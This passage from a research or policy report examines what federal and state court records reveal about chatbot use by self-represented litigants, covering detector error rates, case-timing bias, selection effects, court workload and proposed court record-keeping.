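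- The checks for spillovers, such as clerks' time, landlords' filings and results in the comparison group before and after the trial begins.

Plans can change for good reasons, for example when a rent fund closes or a company withdraws a model. The evaluator should then explain the change in a dated amendment and state whether anyone had already seen results by group.

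## Learning from court records when AI is already in use

A research trial registered today may not have results for two years, and many people are already taking chatbot-written papers to court. Studying the records of their cases costs much less than running a trial. Three 2026 studies have used American federal court records. They are informative about who sues and how much activity the lawsuits create, but none estimates how AI affects a given person's case.

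### Three studies of the federal courts

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million civil cases since federal fiscal year 2005, excluding prisoners' cases and mass lawsuits. For almost two decades, about 11 percent of cases had a party without a lawyer. The share rose to 14.5 percent in fiscal 2024 and 16.8 percent in fiscal 2025, which ended in September. The number of such cases in fiscal 2025 was almost 80 percent higher than the yearly average up to 2022.

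The increase came almost entirely from plaintiffs. Cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896. This limits what we can learn from the figures about eviction and debt cases, where most people without lawyers are defendants.

Shah and Levy also counted the entries on each case's docket, the court's running list of filings, orders and hearings. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158 percent more entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. The mix of results hardly changed. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed 60 percent before ChatGPT and 63 percent afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20 to 23 percent, losses fell from 19 to 13 percent, and wins stayed under 1 percent.

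Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs on three features of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots favor and a varied vocabulary. The study flagged complaints with high enough scores as probably AI-written. Its main comparison covers complaints that people wrote after ChatGPT's release without using a court form. Among those whose cases had ended, courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged complaints and 53.6 percent of the others, a gap of 7.5 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval roughly 2 to 13).

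Among cases that ended in a judgment for one side, plaintiffs with flagged complaints also won slightly less often, 6.4 percent of the time compared with 8.4 percent. The 6.4 percent represents only three wins out of 47, so the difference is almost no evidence either way.

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, used difference-in-differences to check whether the growth in self-representation was part of a wider change in the courts. They compared it with the trend in prisoner petitions, which are lawsuits by people in prison, in the same 89 federal districts. A new filing fee or a change in how clerks record cases would usually affect both groups, so subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the effect. From 2022 to fiscal 2025, self-representation rose 6.6 points more outside prison than inside. The gap between the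 groups had already been shifting slowly in that direction, and removing this earlier trend leaves 5.7 points.

| Study | What it compares | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and Levy | Self-represented cases before and after ChatGPT | Anything else that changed after 2022 |
| Cohen-Sasson | Complaints that look AI-written and complaints that don't | Differences between the people, their cases and how recently they sued |
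| Zhang and colleagues | People outside and inside prison, before and after ChatGPT | Anything else that changed mainly for people outside prison |

### Whether AI caused the increase

The timing fits the spread of AI well. The difference from 2022 that Zhang and colleagues measured grew from 0.3 points in fiscal 2023 to 1.5 in 2024 and 6.6 in 2025, while ChatGPT's weekly users grew from roughly 40 million to 490 million. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the comparison as if the change had begun in various years between 2008 and 2020. None of those years produced an increase of more than 2.4 points, compared with 4.6 for the three years after ChatGPT.

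The pattern across types of cases is also consistent with AI use. In civil rights lawsuits, where the plaintiff usually has to write a complaint, 38.5 percent of plaintiffs had no lawyer in 2025, up from an average of 26.1 percent before 2023. In intellectual property cases, which need much more expertise, that share rose by half a percentage point. Filings did not increase in California's small claims courts, where a plaintiff only fills in a one-page form.

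The prisoner comparison has weaknesses. About nine in ten prisoners already represent themselves, so their rate has little room to rise. The rate outside prison rose by only 5.2 points, and the rest of the 6.6-point estimate comes from a fall in the prisoners' rate. In a second federal dataset, the prisoners' rate for 2025 is slightly above its earlier average instead of below it. The increase outside prison remains, but the exact size of the estimate depends on which records the researchers use.

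A more serious problem would be some other change that affected only people outside prison. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* suggests two such changes, economic hardship and the federal government's retreat from enforcing the law. The hardship argument is that people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer, but those people are defendants, and the increase is among plaintiffs.

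The second suggestion is more plausible. In 2025, federal agencies dropped many cases of the kind they used to bring for consumers and victims of discrimination, so more of those people may have sued on their own. This could explain part of the jump in 2025, but not why the share had already risen to 14.5 percent in fiscal 2024, which ended before the new administration took office.

The share of people without a lawyer can rise while chatbots are spreading for reasons unrelated to AI. In immigration cases, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose by 17 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, as chatbots were spreading. Zhang and colleagues attribute this rise to an enforcement surge, during which many people in detention petitioned the courts for their release.

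AI probably caused much of the overall increase, but we can't tell from these studies how much. Even if AI caused all of it, that would show only that AI led more people to sue without a lawyer. Whether they were better off for suing depends on how their cases ended, which is much harder to interpret from the records.

### Cases that have not finished

In a hypothetical set of 100 lawsuits, courts dismiss 60, 50 within six months and ten later. The other 40 settle, ten within six months and 30 later. An evaluator who checks at six months will find 60 finished cases, 50 of them dismissed, for a dismissal rate of 83 percent. After two years, when all the cases have ended, the rate is 60 percent. The earlier rate is higher because settlements take longer than dismissals.

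This problem affects any comparison of old cases with recent ones. Shah and Levy give every case the same amount of time by including only cases filed at least 180 days before their data end and counting only results from each case's first 180 days. They leave out a 2016 case that settled after a year, just as they leave out a 2025 case that is still open.

This makes the comparison fair, but only for cases that end quickly. By a rough calculation from Shah and Levy's counts, the results cover between a third and two fifths of self-represented cases. If a chatbot helped people survive an early motion to dismiss and settle a year later, their cases would not appear in the results. A longer window would include more of these cases, but it would exclude the most recent ones, which are the most likely to involve AI. Shah and Levy therefore also report results for windows of 90, 270 and 365 days.

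Unfinished cases are a bigger problem for Cohen-Sasson's comparison, which includes every case that had ended, however long it had been open. Because AI use grew quickly, the flagged complaints are probably newer on average than the unflagged ones. The table uses the invented lawsuits above to compare two groups that differ only in when people filed.

| | Filed two years ago | Filed six months ago | Finished so far | Dismissed so far | Dismissal rate |
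|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unflagged complaints | 80 | 20 | 92 | 58 | 63% |
| 100 flagged complaints | 40 | 60 | 76 | 54 | 71% |

In this made-up example, courts will eventually dismiss 60 percent of both groups, but for now the gap is 8 points, about the same as in the real data. A gap of this size could therefore arise without any difference between the complaints, though the example doesn't prove that the real gap arose this way. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that many recent cases are still pending and that the results describe only finished cases. Comparing flagged and unflagged complaints filed in the same month, the same number of days after filing, would show how much of the gap remains.

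### What text detectors get wrong

Court files rarely record whether someone used AI, so researchers have to infer it from the writing. Shah and Levy ran Pangram, a commercial AI detector, on 1,600 federal complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. The sample includes lawyers' complaints, although the critic at Georgetown Law describes all of them as coming from self-represented people. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1 percent of those from 2023, 3.5 percent from 2024, 10.5 percent from 2025 and 18 percent from early 2026.

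Old complaints are a good test for false alarms, because people wrote nearly all of them without AI. A false-alarm rate of one in 800 is reassuring, but relatively few of the complaints in the archive come from self-represented people. The Georgetown critic points to research in which detectors often mistook the writing of non-native English speakers for AI, and a sample of mostly lawyers' work can't rule out that problem. Old complaints also can't show how much AI writing the detector misses, since they contain almost none.

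A Stanford team tested whether detectors miss AI writing in court filings. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), describes how the team combined comparison documents with filings from Charlotin's database that judges had found to cite nonexistent cases. AI almost certainly helped write those filings, but existing detectors, including Pangram, either failed to recognize the AI writing or needed extensive tuning first. Shah and Levy's 18 percent may therefore be well below the true share.

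Pangram has trouble with other specialized writing too. In tests reported in *SnapJudge* (2026), a newer version detected only about 32 percent of AI-written mathematical proofs when given text extracted from a PDF. Proofs are very different from complaints, but researchers also usually get court filings as PDFs, many of which are scans.

The detector's settings can matter more than the choice of detector. The Stanford team found that one detector flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, depending on how they set it up. An evaluator who reports a single figure without explaining the settings could have gotten almost any other figure by changing them.

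### AI in two California counties

After calibrating the detectors, the Stanford team estimated how common AI-assisted drafting was in two Bay Area counties, Santa Clara and San Francisco. More than a third of this year's civil lawsuits there, excluding debt collection, show signs of AI use. In Santa Clara, the share was close to zero in 2022. According to KQED, the researchers believe theirs is the first such measurement in state trial courts.

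AI use grew much faster among people without lawyers. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that 72 percent of self-represented plaintiffs' complaints in Santa Clara showed signs of AI this year, up from 19 percent in 2024. About a third of lawyers' complaints did too. The overall share was only somewhat above a third, so most complaints must have come from lawyers, who probably also filed most of the AI-assisted ones.

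The method seems better suited to counting AI use than to judging its results. It estimates how many filings look more like those with invented citations than like those from before ChatGPT. But the filings with invented citations come from people who used AI carelessly enough for a judge to object, so a detector calibrated on them may catch careless use more easily than careful use. If flagged complaints then did badly in court, part of the reason could be that the detector had picked out the bad ones.

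Even a detector without this bias would make the comparison less clear. Suppose people wrote 400 of 1,000 complaints with AI, and the detector flags half of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest.

| | Written with AI | Written without AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 30 | 230 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 570 | 770 |

The detector flags 23 percent of the complaints, although the true share is 40 percent. An evaluator who knows both error rates can recover the true share:

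**True share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of AI writing caught − false alarm rate) = (0.23 − 0.05) ÷ (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.40**

The detector's errors also distort the comparison of outcomes. If courts dismiss 62 percent of the complaints written with AI and 52 percent of the others, the dismissal rate will be about 61 percent for flagged complaints and 55 percent for unflagged ones. The measured gap is 6 points instead of the true 10 because the detector puts half the AI-written complaints in the wrong group. This calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the quality of the complaints.

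Some AI use leaves no trace in the writing, especially on forms such as eviction answers. In Cohen-Sasson's data, the flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points among complaints that people wrote freely, but by only 4.3 points among those on court forms. If a chatbot persuades someone not to sue, there is no filing to examine.

### People who use AI and people who don't

Even if a detector sorted every complaint correctly and every case had ended, the people who filed flagged complaints would still differ from those who filed the others. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79.4 percent of flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the data before, compared with 70.2 percent of the others. Flagged complaints were also much more common in some parts of the country. They made up 33.3 percent of complaints in the federal Tenth Circuit, which includes Colorado and Utah, and 14.9 percent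 in the Ninth, which includes California.

First-time plaintiffs may be more likely to sue in the wrong court or leave out a required fact, whether or not they use AI. Judges in some circuits may also dismiss cases more readily. Either could make flagged complaints look worse even if AI did no harm. An evaluator can adjust for the court and the plaintiff's earlier lawsuits, but can't adjust for the strength of the case, as in the studies of lawyers.

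AI may even have improved the flagged complaints. Dan Ho, a law professor and co-author of the Stanford study, told Focal News that AI could improve complaints by people who would otherwise have had little access to legal knowledge. Court records can't confirm this, because they don't contain the complaints these people would have written on their own.

### When AI brings in new cases

People who would not have sued without AI make the overall success rate hard to interpret. Suppose that before chatbots, 100 people a year sue without a lawyer and 40 succeed, meaning they win or get a fair settlement. AI then helps 100 similar people write better complaints, and 45 succeed. It also leads another 60 people with weaker cases to sue, and 12 of them succeed.

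| | Cases | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| After AI: people who would have sued anyway | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| After AI: new entrants | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| After AI: everyone | 160 | 57 | 36% |

The success rate falls from 40 to about 36 percent, even though AI raised the chances of people who would have sued anyway and helped 12 others get something they would not have sought without it. An evaluator who saw only the first and last rows might conclude that AI makes people more likely to lose.

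The court can't fill in the two middle rows, because a case file doesn't show whether the plaintiff would have sued without AI. From the totals alone, AI could have done nothing for the original 100 while 17 of the new entrants succeeded, or 17 more of the original 100 could have succeeded while every new entrant lost. If AI harmed nobody's chances, its effect on people who would have sued anyway could be anything from 0 to 17 percentage points. Without that assumption, AI may even have hurt them.

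A steady success rate is just as ambiguous. If 19 of the new entrants had succeeded instead of 12, the overall rate would have stayed at 40 percent even though AI helped both groups. Shah and Levy find a similar mix of results before and after ChatGPT, but AI may still have had an effect. It could have improved some people's complaints while drawing in weaker cases, or drawn in similar cases without improving any of them.

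The number of successes can be more informative than the rate because, as Cohen-Sasson points out, if more people sue and the win rate stays the same, more people win. In Shah and Levy's data, settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. Some of the extra settlements may have helped people who would otherwise have got nothing, but the records don't show the terms or what would have happened without AI.

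More successes don't necessarily mean a net benefit either. In the invented example, there are 17 more successes, but the number of people who lose also rises by 43, from 60 to 103. Plaintiffs as a group benefit only if a failed lawsuit harms them less than about 40 percent as much as a success helps them (17 ÷ 43). This doesn't count the harm to the people they sued, some of whom did nothing wrong.

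People who give up their lawyers can distort the rate in the opposite direction. Suppose 20 people with strong cases use a chatbot instead of a lawyer, and 11 succeed, when 14 would have succeeded with lawyers. Adding them to the original 100 raises the self-represented success rate from 40 to 42.5 percent, even though three fewer people succeeded because of the switch.

So far, it seems unlikely that many people have switched away from lawyers. The number of federal cases with lawyers has not clearly fallen, and Zhang and colleagues found that households' spending on legal services in 2025 was 12 percent above its earlier trend. But many people could still have switched, because new clients could have replaced them.

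### More work for courts

Docket entries per court rose 158 percent because there were more self-represented cases and each one produced more entries. Entries per case in the first 180 days rose 38 percent, from 16.9 to 23.3, which implies that the number of these cases per court rose about 87 percent (1.38 × 1.87 ≈ 2.58). The 158 percent figure is for the latest quarter that Shah and Levy could observe in full. The average increase over the whole period since ChatGPT's release was 64 percent.

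Entries per case also rose 23 percent, from 18.2 to 22.5, when both sides had lawyers. Lawyers use AI too, so this increase may have the same cause as the one among self-represented people. In self-represented cases, entries per case rose 48 percent in areas of law where going without a lawyer was already common, such as civil rights and foreclosure, but hardly rose in more complex areas.

Docket entries are a crude measure of work, because a one-line notice counts as much as a 40-page motion. Some of the added entries may also be orders in which a judge explains to a plaintiff what is missing from the complaint. So the 158 percent figure can't be used directly as the increase in hours when calculating net benefit. The self-represented cases also don't seem to be taking longer, since about the same share ended within 180 days as before the pandemic.

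That could change if filings keep growing, because only Congress can add federal judgeships. Arbel (2025) warns in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* that gains in access to justice might be lost in its delivery. If judges had half as much time for each case, even people who never used AI would be worse off. A trial that randomized individuals within one court would miss this spillover.

The Georgetown critic objects to calling these cases a burden, partly because Shah and Levy did not show that the new cases are weaker. The objection has some force if many of the new cases are good claims by people who previously didn't sue because they couldn't write a complaint. The critic also worries that companies could use AI to file debt lawsuits in bulk, which might add far more work for state courts than self-represented plaintiffs do. Anyone measuring the work that chatbots create for courts should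 therefore collect the same figures for cases in which lawyers use AI.

### What courts would need to record

Better records would remove several of these problems without a trial:

| What to record | What it would make possible |
|---|---|
| Whether each party used AI, and whether for advice, drafting or translation | Studying AI use without a text detector, including by defendants and people who use forms |
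| Each use of the court's own tool, with the date and case number | Checking whether help arrived before the deadline |
| The dates when each party had a lawyer | Spotting people who switched from a lawyer to AI during a case |
| The reason for each dismissal, and whether the plaintiff may file again | Separating a hopeless claim from a mistake the plaintiff can fix |
| Settlement terms | Telling good settlements from bad ones |
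| Judges' and clerks' time on a random sample of cases | Measuring added work in hours |
| The full text of a random sample of filings | Avoiding archives that leave out many self-represented people |

Cohen-Sasson would have benefited from knowing why cases were dismissed. Most of the gap between flagged and unflagged complaints was in a leftover category called "other dismissal," which covered 45.3 percent of flagged cases and 40 percent of unflagged ones. That category could include both frivolous claims and good claims that were missing a paragraph.

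Reliable answers about AI use are hard to get. Some courts already require people to disclose it. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank, the federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires a statement on the first page of any filing that AI helped write, while New York's state courts discourage such rules. These public statements are a poor source of data because people who fear a sanction have a reason to leave them out. Disclosure may also change how the judge reads the filing, so an evaluator could mistake the effect of the disclosure for an effect of the AI.

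A confidential survey would work better. The court could send a few questions to a random sample of parties, keep the answers from the judge and promise not to use them against anyone. The sample should include defendants who never responded to the lawsuit. In Los Angeles, sampling one in 20 eviction cases would mean surveying about 2,350 tenants a year. If they all answered, the court's estimate of the share who used AI would be accurate to within about 2 percentage points.

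The survey would still miss people who asked for help and then didn't sue. To reach them, the court could ask people who visit its website or help desk for permission to contact them three months later.

Not every court can afford all of this. In Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*, Bridget McCormack of the American Arbitration Association says that courts' resources differ dramatically, even within a state. A poorer court could start with the survey and the logs from its own tool, which cost little to keep if someone plans for them before the tool launches.

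Even complete records of who used AI would not remove selection. To do that, the evaluator needs a change in access to the tool that is unrelated to people's cases. A court that launches its tool in one courthouse at a time could compare how outcomes change in each, as Cassidy and Currie did with New York's zip codes. An outage might also help. If the tool is offline for three days, the evaluator can compare tenants whose deadlines fall on those days with tenants whose deadlines fell the week before. Both comparisons require the court to record the exact dates when the tool was available. A single outage would affect few tenants, so several courts would have to pool their data.
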